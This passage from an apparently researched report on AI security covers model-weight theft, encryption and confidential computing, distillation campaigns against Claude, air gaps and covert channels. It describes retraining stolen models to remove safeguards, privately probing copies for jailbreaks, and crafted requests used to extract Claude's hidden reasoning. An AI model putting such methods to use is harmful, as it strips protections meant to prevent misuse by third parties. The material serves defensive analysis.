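Many programs lack a team like Mozilla's. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. It had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

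Anthropic attributed the low number partly to timing, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and partly to patches it had failed to count. But when Garrity checked nearly five months into the project, the public record listed only 202 fixed flaws out of 26,153 findings. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421, still under 2%. Most of the findings had never reached a maintainer, because people first have to check whether each one is real and serious, which the AI cannot yet do reliably. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

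Companies that repair their own code are much faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. This suggests that the main obstacle is a shortage of people with the time and authority to make repairs. Finding flaws cheaply can therefore leave a large store of confirmed but unrepaired flaws, which would be very valuable to a thief.

A patch doesn't protect equipment that nobody updates. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software on it depends on something older than the iPhone. Attackers can use AI to turn published flaws into attacks on thousands of such machines while their owners wait for budgets and approvals. Finding more flaws in this equipment increases the risk unless the owner can replace or disconnect it.

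It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more across all software. In *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), written for ISRG, the non-profit behind the web security service Let's Encrypt, Josh Aas doubts that human researchers could now reduce a program's vulnerabilities more effectively than AI. But he does not know which side will gain more overall.

### Attacks that need no coding mistake

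Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that some security flaws are invisible in the code because they depend on what people wanted. For example, a program might let every employee download the customer database. Whether that is a flaw depends on who is supposed to have access, which the code may not specify. Many services also run across several organisations that do not share their code, so no one can examine the whole system.

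Better access to documents and staff would help an AI with the first problem, and more sharing between companies would help with the second. Neither would stop someone from logging in with stolen credentials, as happened at Fireworks AI. If zero-days become rare and expensive, attackers will have more reason to steal passwords, bribe employees and look for badly configured machines.

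## Why does copying make an AI model hard to protect?

Stealing a model usually means copying its files, whether the intruder uses a zero-day, a stolen password or a bribed employee. The owner keeps the originals and the service keeps running as before. The theft leaves at most a trace, such as a log entry for an unusually large transfer, and the owner may overlook it.

### What a copy gives its holder

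A copy of the weights works as well as the original, and so does a copy of the copy. Suppose a thief shares a model with nine other people, and each of the ten has a 10% chance of letting it leak onto the internet. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

A company can disable a stolen password by changing it, but it cannot disable stolen model weights, because they run on the thief's machines without needing anything from the company. A court could order the thief to delete the weights, but nobody could confirm that no other copy exists. The commercial loss shrinks with time, since newer models soon outperform the stolen one. If the model can help build a biological weapon, that danger shrinks less, because the model keeps this ability after better ones appear.

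Someone with a copy of a model can also study it in private for as long as they like. Suppose that one in 100,000 prompts of some kind gets past the model's refusals, and that the developer suspends an account after 50 suspicious attempts. An attacker using the ordinary service would go through about 2,000 accounts on average before succeeding. Someone with a copy could make 100,000 attempts without the developer noticing. RAND estimates a cost of under half a cent for 750 words, so 100,000 answers of 750 words or fewer would cost less than $500.

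A stolen copy of a model has the same weaknesses as the original, as long as the developer still uses the same weights. An attacker can practise on the copy and target the real service only after finding an attack that works. Running separate filters on the service gives the developer some protection, because the attacker cannot practise against them without stealing them too. The developer can also retrain the model, but it gets no warning that it needs to, because the attacker looks for weaknesses in private.

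A thief who only wants an unrestricted model has the easier option of retraining a stolen one to remove its safeguards. Gekker and colleagues point out that many safeguards are in the weights, and that further training on relatively few examples can remove them without making the model less capable. Unlike a cleverly worded prompt, which may produce unsafe answers for a while, retraining produces an unrestricted model that the thief can pass on to others.

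### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A thief who copies encrypted weights from a drive cannot use them without the key. But to run the model, a computer normally has to decrypt the weights into its memory, because it needs to multiply and add the original numbers. An attacker who can read that memory can copy the decrypted weights.

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that a service loads a model's weights once and keeps them in memory for as long as it runs, so they are exposed that whole time. Developers also put the same weights on many machines, often in data centres that belong to someone else. Serving more customers therefore means making more copies that a thief could steal.

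Homomorphic encryption would solve this problem because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judged it not yet mature enough for AI models, the largest of which have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights.

A thief can also copy encrypted files now and wait for someone to find a way to break the encryption. This risk became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to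 those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Computational Complexity's *Cryptography Primer* (2026) says the weaknesses almost certainly do not affect private-key encryption, in which the same secret key locks and unlocks the data. This is the usual way to encrypt stored files. The weaknesses matter more for public-key methods, which let two computers set up a secure connection without sharing a secret first. If an attacker recorded weights as they travelled over such a connection, better encryption in 2027 would not protect that recording.

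### Program obfuscation

Another approach, program obfuscation, turns the whole model into a program that anyone can run but nobody can understand. Ideally, someone with the obfuscated program could learn no more from it than they could by sending inputs to the original and reading its outputs.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and co-authors proved that no method can scramble every program so that having its code reveals no more than being able to run it. A simplified version of their argument uses a program that contains two secrets, a password and a reply. If a user enters the password, the program returns the reply. If a user enters a program, it runs that program on the password and reveals both secrets if the result is the correct reply. Someone who can only send inputs has no realistic way to guess either secret. But anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can enter the code itself as the input.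 The program then runs that copy on the password, gets the correct reply and reveals both secrets.

The program in this proof is contrived, so the result does not show that language models are impossible to obfuscate. But it did lead researchers to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). *Obfuscation* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes iO as a twenty-year project with many failed attempts. Suppose two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input. If someone obfuscates one with iO, nobody can tell which of the two it was. iO can therefore guarantee to hide a secret only if another program of the same size could give the same outputs without containing the secret.

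In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai proved that iO is possible if certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Other researchers had broken earlier candidates (Allen School, 2020). The proof made four assumptions. One is that it is hard to solve large systems of linear equations that contain small random errors. This problem is closely related to lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Another assumption concerns mathematical groups built from elliptic curves. A later version of the proof dropped the assumption about linear equations but kept the one about groups.

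On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new way for a quantum computer to attack lattice-based encryption standards, which bears on both assumptions. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports a panel of cryptographers' estimate that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, which is hopelessly impractical. The panel found no new attack for conventional computers and no better quantum attack on simpler, less structured lattices. The assumption about equations with errors concerns these less structured lattices, so it still stands.

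The assumption about elliptic curves is now more doubtful. According to Computational Complexity, the New York Times reported that the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI found are in elliptic-curve protocols. The companies have not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the special curves used for iO are also weak. If they are, both versions of the proof may rest on a false assumption.

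A large enough quantum computer would break these constructions (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025, *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*). Researchers don't yet know whether any form of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) can withstand one. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) note in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* that all the lattice-based candidates rely on new assumptions, many of which researchers have already shown to be false. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) shows that the usual kind of proof cannot establish the security of a quantum version of iO from any assumption that an efficient test could refute, unless that assumption is false.

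Even if all the assumptions hold, iO is far too slow for a language model. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) estimates that the mainstream methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer method is much faster but still infeasible, and it relies on less tested assumptions. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, from the newsletter of the Zero Knowledge podcast, reports that obfuscating a circuit with 4 bits can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB file. The Ethereum Foundation's PSE team, which works on making iO practical, set itself a 2026 target of programs that accept at least 64 bits of input, enough for eight letters of text.

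Obfuscation would also not stop a thief from copying the program and running it. It could make the safeguards much harder to remove, since the thief could not read the weights or easily retrain them. But the thief would still have a working model to query without limit.

### Confidential computing

Developers can already use confidential computing, which protects weights with hardware while a computer is using them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to arrange it. A typical one works like this:

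1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and stores the decryption key on a separate key server.
2. The processor on the machine that will run the model sets aside an isolated area of memory, an enclave, which even the operating system cannot read. It also turns off the debugging tools that could show what happens inside.
3. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. The signed result is an attestation.
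4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the owner approved. If both are correct, it releases the decryption key to the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights, computes the answer and encrypts it before sending it out.

Large models run mostly on specialised AI chips, so the protection also has to cover those chips and their connection to the main processor. Some AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, have built-in support for this.

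With confidential computing, a developer no longer has to trust everyone who can log in to the cloud provider's machines, but it still has to trust the chip maker, the secrecy of the signing keys and the approved software. Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is free of flaws, so an approved program that leaks the weights would still receive the decryption key. Confidential computing also does not protect copies stored elsewhere, such as in an insecure backup.

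Physical access is a serious weakness. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can forge an attestation, so the key server sends the decryption key to a machine with no enclave. The researchers also used forged attestations to bypass confidential computing on Nvidia's AI chips.

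A thief with physical access may be able to recover the weights by probing the hardware directly, without forging anything. Jain and colleagues explain that even with confidential computing turned on, Nvidia's AI chips keep the weights unencrypted in their main memory, because encrypting it would slow every calculation too much. The chips only control which software may read that memory. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier work that reconstructed a neural network exactly by observing the data that passed between a computer's processor and its AI chip, though without confidential computing, which encrypts that traffic.

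These attacks require physical access to the machine, which most criminals cannot get. But a data centre's own technicians have it, and confidential computing was supposed to make it unnecessary to trust them. Jain and colleagues say that most models run without confidential computing, which they estimate adds a delay of roughly 10–20%. They propose software that scatters the weights around the chip's memory so that a raw copy is difficult to piece together, but they aim only to make theft harder, not to prevent it.

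### Chips and modules designed to hold weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, lists what current AI chips would need in order to resist attacks by the strongest states. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on an enclave in the main processor, so a break-in there could expose the AI chip too. The draft calls for the AI chip to control its own memory and run only signed code, and for protection against tampering wherever data is unencrypted, including the parts of the chip that do the calculations. Commercial chip makers currently exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to withstand.

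Even if the chip ran only approved operations, an attacker might combine several harmless ones into a sequence that leaks the weights, and current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. The draft suggests having the chip enforce an approved order of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code that someone has checked as a whole. Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers who want them by the task force's target of 2028 or 2029 have to influence designs now.

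Gekker and colleagues describe a more radical proposal, the secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing with them inside. Banks and other companies already keep encryption keys in sealed devices. Those devices do fairly simple calculations, but this one would need the power of a full AI chip. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights. Its simplicity might also make it possible to prove the design secure, which is probably impractical for an ordinary AI chip with billions of transistors.

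Nobody has yet built such a tamper-resistant module. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to take several years. It would have to run fast enough for everyday use, with a suggested speed loss of under 10%. Attackers could still partly copy a model by asking it many questions, so the module would also have to limit what the answers reveal. A module that only answers questions would protect only finished models. During training, the weights change constantly and researchers need to work with them, so those copies would need other protection.

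### Research know-how

All these methods rely on keeping weights in a few controlled places. SL2 in RAND's framework already requires developers to keep weights only on servers, which rules out theft from a lost laptop. Research know-how is much harder to confine, because it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

In their July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as RAND's earlier work. Most come from the 38 that RAND listed for model weights, but six are new: getting staff to reveal information in conversation, recruiting former employees, watching or listening from outside a building, doing so from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights. Even amateurs could use several of the 44, because these depend on mistakes such as exposed passwords.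 The 20 experts who took part worried most about people. Gekker and colleagues mention a recent case in which a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

The report defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), one for each class of attacker in RAND's earlier framework. Each level adds to the one below and assumes suitable protection for the weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them.

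| Level | Attackers it is meant to withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private AI systems for internal tests; intrusion detection |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with their own access lists; no personal devices for AI research |
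| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Disconnected networks; soundproofed rooms; strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work on sensitive insights; on-site living quarters; nobody works in more than one top compartment |

The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that no single person has all of it. Even a state's spy on the staff could then take only one part. But AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which strict compartments make difficult. AI tools can also undermine the compartments. For example, a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might show one team's secrets to another.

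The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels. At the higher levels, they broadly accepted that strong protection was necessary against states and would be very costly, but disagreed about whether it was worth it. That depends partly on how long an insight will stay valuable. Some techniques give a company an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them independently, and for those, restrictions that slow down research could do the company more harm than a leak.

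## How much can be taken by asking a model questions?

A model's answers depend on its weights, so each answer can reveal something about them even if the developer keeps every copy safe. Suppose a model predicts house prices by multiplying the floor area by one number and adding another. Anyone who sees its predictions for two houses of different sizes can work out both numbers and stop paying for the service. A language model has far too many numbers for its users to recover them all this way, but they can still take a great deal.

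Extraction recovers a model's weights, or an equivalent set of numbers. Distillation trains another model on the first model's answers, so that it acquires some of the same abilities with its own weights. Extraction has mostly been studied in research, while distillation became the subject of an international dispute in 2026.

### Recovering the weights

In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that they could copy simple models from commercial services almost perfectly. Copying two models on Amazon's service took 650 and 1,485 queries, and less than three minutes each. Services could make copying harder by leaving out the confidence score that came with each prediction, but the researchers found that copying was still possible.

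Language models looked much safer until 2024, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For under $20 in queries, they recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a figure OpenAI had kept secret, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The method could not recover the earlier layers, so it did not yield enough of a model to run it.

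Copying a whole language model by asking it questions would take an enormous number of answers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. A 750-word answer takes up about five kilobytes, so it would take some 400 million answers to match the size of the weights, and most of that text would reveal nothing new about the weights.

### What distillation transfers

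Distillation needs far fewer answers because the student, the model being trained, doesn't have to match the weights of the teacher, the model it learns from. Whoever is training the student gives the teacher many tasks, keeps the good answers and adjusts the student until it tends to produce similar ones. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The most valuable material is usually the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

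DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained several smaller "student" models on about 800,000 examples produced mainly with R1, its reasoning model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). On a 2024 American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%. When DeepSeek instead had the same starting model practise on problems without R1's answers, it scored only 47.0%. A student with 1.5 billion weights scored just 28.9% after training on the same examples. Distillation can therefore bring a student's performance close to its teacher's, but only if the student is already capable.

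Even a few examples can help. For *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, and its score on the same competition rose from about 27% to 50%. The competition has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little, but this one is large. The model probably already had most of the knowledge and learned to use it at greater length, since a thousand examples can hardly have taught it much mathematics.

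Facts transfer less well than methods, because a model trained on another model's answers can pick up only the facts that appear in them. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its confident style but little of its factual accuracy.

A distilled model may inherit none of the original model's safeguards. Whoever trains it can leave out the original's refusals, and the separate filters on the original service are not copied, although the developer can add new safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is consistent with DeepSeek's finding that distilled models learn to reason, a skill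 useful in almost any field.

### The campaigns made public in 2026

In February, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said it had been the victim of distillation attacks. Google's example involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. The fullest public figures come from Anthropic, first in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), then in a June letter to two senators and its September report.

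| Accused company | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million | (included above) |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | (included above) |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba, May to July | September | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 on the busiest day |

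The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals should not be added together.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The accused companies mostly reached it through "transfer stations", services that resell access using accounts opened with false identities, stolen cards or stolen keys. Anthropic linked the accounts to companies through network addresses and details of the requests, and traced some to individual DeepSeek researchers. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity. The evidence is reasonably specific, but outsiders cannot check most of it.

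Buying answers on this scale is cheap compared with developing a leading model. Claude Fable costs about five cents per 750 words, based on the price given in Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). At that rate, 151 million answers of that length would cost about $7.5 million. The distiller would also have to pay for the questions and for training the student model.

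On 8 September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and says that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

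Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after the first versions of V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions and got the period wrong. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI lets anyone download that model. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory alone for which model trained which, though they don't refute the main accusation.

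It is also unclear how much the campaigns improved the Chinese models. A large number of exchanges shows that a company put effort into distillation, but not how much it benefited, and a company that distils on a large scale may also do a lot of original research. The published counts therefore do not justify the word "core".

### The replies

The companies have said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when it went to press. Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment on the June letter, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

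After the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of drawing on Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model, one Moonshot employee replied. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes Randy Xia's joke that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Two weeks would be very short for developing a whole model, but Fable had also been available before 12 June, when US restrictions led Anthropic to switch it off, as AsiaOne reported at the time. Moonshot could also have added Fable's answers late in K3's training. The timing therefore makes it unlikely that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but doesn't make a smaller contribution unlikely. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation, though this was before the September advisory.

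China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 27 July, saying in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that they lacked evidence and legal backing. It also called them a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. After the advisory, a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance and called on Washington to stop its "smears", according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

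### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

The White House called the campaigns theft of intellectual property. In its February post, Anthropic made the narrower charge that they broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Others regard distillation as normal. In a letter published on 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it an essential technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised data acquisition. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed the letter. Caixin's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that Meta released an open-weight model soon afterwards and openly described its use of distillation.

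US companies also train on the output of Chinese models. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, a US company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But K2.5 is an open-weight model, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to use it. The comparison shows that training on the output of another company's model is common, but it does not show that gaining access through false accounts was acceptable.

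Judging the access separately from the training removes much of the disagreement. Opening accounts with stolen cards is fraud whatever the customer does with the answers, and using a service against its terms is a breach of contract. It is much less clear whether training a model on the answers is also illegal. A compliance professional told Caixin that neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which is why US companies lobbied their government instead of suing. Anthropic's own position is also awkward because it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books, a contrast Fortune (2026) drew in February.

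The campaigns can also harm people outside the industry. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude to collect its responses. Some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and company data, and many of the users were customers of services popular in the United States and Europe.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

Rate limits, which cap how much one account can ask, do little against someone with thousands of accounts. The campaign in the June letter averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than many ordinary users send. The average while accounts were open was probably higher, since Anthropic would have closed some early. On Alibaba's busiest day, each account averaged up to about 860 exchanges. With a limit of 100 a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to match that day's total, but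 the limit would also have stopped many programmers whose coding agents send hundreds of requests a day.

Identity checks make each new account more expensive. Anthropic has tightened them for students, security researchers and start-ups, whose programmes distillers exploited most often. People in those groups who don't have the right documents may lose access. The checks don't stop someone who uses a real customer's stolen key. Accounts are also easy to replace in bulk. One reseller ran more than 20,000 at once, and when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some companies buy saved conversations from resellers, so they don't need accounts.

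Hiding the reasoning trace withholds the most useful training material. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google stopped showing Gemini's because it feared distillation. Hiding the trace also makes it harder for honest users to check how the model reached an answer and find where it went wrong. Attackers can still extract some hidden reasoning. Anthropic describes a company that tested more than 12,000 requests designed to reveal Claude's reasoning. Claude's defences rejected the vast majority, but the company then used the successful ones on a larger scale. According to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026), in October the security firm Xint reported a flaw that let its researchers move OpenAI's hidden reasoning between models.

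Looking for unusual patterns of queries does not affect most users, as long as the detector does not wrongly flag them. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. Anthropic caught MiniMax this way before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, though a start-up may do the same on the day it launches a product. Because few customers are distillers, even a fairly accurate detector can flag many honest ones. Distillers can also hide by mixing their queries with a reseller's ordinary traffic.

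The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make them less useful as training data. This is the most worrying of the defences for honest customers, because one who is wrongly suspected may rely on slightly worse code or analysis without ever finding out, whereas one whose account is wrongly suspended knows about it and can appeal. The distillers may notice the alterations, since according to the advisory they already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

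All these defences work better against large campaigns than small ones. Limiting a distiller to 100,000 exchanges instead of 100 million would limit how many skills it could copy, but the s1 experiment needed only 1,000 examples for a large gain in mathematics. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can win the contest with distillers. Distillers also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic has observed no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use.

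## What does disconnecting a system from the internet achieve?

Attackers usually work over the internet, whether they use a zero-day, a stolen password or thousands of fraudulent accounts. In 2024 RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Under its SL5 benchmark, weights therefore stay on a completely disconnected network, except for the copies that serve customers.

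Disconnection stops attackers who can reach a system only through a network. It does not stop attacks that arrive on a device someone carries in or in newly delivered equipment, and it makes a model much less useful. Two designs published in 2026 try to address these problems, but neither has been built.

### Air gaps and one-way links

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside world. It prevents attackers from using a stolen password unless they can physically reach the system, and from exploiting a software flaw unless they can find another way to send the software data. It also hinders intruders who get malicious software inside, because they normally use the internet to send it commands and retrieve the data it collects.

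Many companies isolate their sensitive machines only partly, commonly by putting them on a separate network that connects to other networks at a few guarded points. A stricter option is a data diode, which is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, typically with a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. Software cannot reverse the flow, because the receiving end has no light source. The sender also gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so it usually sends extra data to make up for losses.

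| Arrangement | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network with guarded connections | Direct attacks from the internet on the inner machines | Attacks that exploit flaws in the guard or use valid credentials |
| Diode that lets data in | Theft over the link; remote control that needs replies | Malicious files and updates |
| Diode that lets data out | Commands and malicious files sent over the link | Secrets leaving over the link |
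| Air gap | All attacks over a network | Whatever people carry in or out; compromised equipment; physical signals |

A single data diode cannot support an ordinary AI service, because it passes data in only one direction and the service must both receive questions and send answers. A company could use two diodes, one in each direction, and inspect each flow separately, but every answer would still carry some information out.

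Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, propose running the model on the user's own terminal, which receives data by broadcast or through a diode and sends nothing back. This protects the user's questions and files but does little to keep a developer's weights secret, since every terminal holds a copy of the model. Srinivasan and Vasu have applied to patent the design, so they have a commercial interest in it.

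### Intrusions into disconnected networks

The best-known attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, which was discovered in 2010. This malicious software sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. RAND cites a 2019 news report that a mechanic allegedly brought Stuxnet in on a USB device and plugged the device into either the control systems or an engineer's machine. Stuxnet could do its damage without sending any data out, so a device that blocked only outgoing data would not have helped.

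In 2008 a program called Agent.btz infected US Department of Defense computers. RAND traces it to a USB device that someone found in a car park on a military base in the Middle East. The incident led to the creation of US Cyber Command.

The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 sets of malicious tools then publicly known to target air-gapped networks, covering 15 years of attacks. All 17 did some kind of spying and used USB drives to move data in or out. They all targeted Windows computers, according to SecurityWeek, and all had suspected links to a state, according to RAND.

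Nearly half of these tools could receive commands and return results, not just smuggle data out. An air gap therefore does not always prevent remote control, but it does slow communication to the pace at which people carry drives back and forth.

The total of 17 is a minimum. The oldest known sample, from a tool called USBStealer, dates from 2005, but no one described it publicly until 2014. Researchers revealed four of the 17 in the first half of 2020. This could mean attacks were becoming more common or defenders were getting better at finding them.

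The attacks have continued. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a later ESET investigation of GoldenJackal, a group that stole sensitive information from disconnected European government systems at least three times, again using USB drives. ESET could not link the group to a particular state, according to TechFinitive's *GoldenJackal attacks prove that air-gapped security still isn’t enough*.

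Removing the USB ports is the obvious defence, and ESET calls it the ultimate protection. Where staff need some ports, it recommends cleaning every drive before anyone plugs it in. AI weights are also harder to steal this way because they are large. A spy can fit thousands of documents on any USB stick, but 2,000 gigabytes of weights would need a big drive and, at ordinary speeds, hours of copying. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for rules strict enough that even people with approved access cannot take large amounts of data out of the room.

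### Accidents, emergencies and suppliers

Air gaps also fail by accident. Many classified networks run automatic tests for anything that can communicate with the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year on such networks, though RAND does not specify whether this figure is a total or per network. Either way, staff have to keep restoring the air gap, and a patient attacker can wait for a lapse.

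An isolated network is especially vulnerable during an emergency. RAND warns that an attacker might disrupt an important service, hoping that staff will connect outside equipment to the network to fix it. SL5 forbids such connections even for a critical fault, which means accepting a longer outage.

An air gap also doesn't protect against equipment that was compromised before it arrived. For decades, dozens of countries encrypted their secrets with machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG, which the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. The machines' encryption had been weakened, and disconnecting them from the internet would not have fixed it. SL5 therefore limits hardware and software to what a company develops itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. Few AI companies could make their own advanced chips, so most would have to trust a supplier.

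Closing the remote routes makes the people who work inside the air gap more attractive targets. An insider already crosses the air gap as part of the job, so does not need to defeat it. SL5 requires supervision for everyone who enters, including the most senior staff.

### Covert channels and physical emissions

Even without a careless employee or a compromised supplier, a program inside an isolated system may be able to pass information out. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except the program that called it. He imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service that someone else wrote. Lampson pointed out that if the service leaks the data, there will generally be no sign of it.

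Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes Lampson's three kinds of channel. Legitimate channels are a program's declared outputs, such as the bill that a service sends. Storage channels are places where a program can explicitly write information, such as files. Covert channels are mechanisms that nobody intended to carry information. For example, a program can change how busy a computer is, and another program may detect this because it runs more slowly.

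Two years later Steven Lipner replied that designers could close the first two kinds with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he reasoned that to hide timing signals, a system would have to give each program a private clock that depended only on that program's own activity. Even this might fail, because users can look at a clock on the wall.

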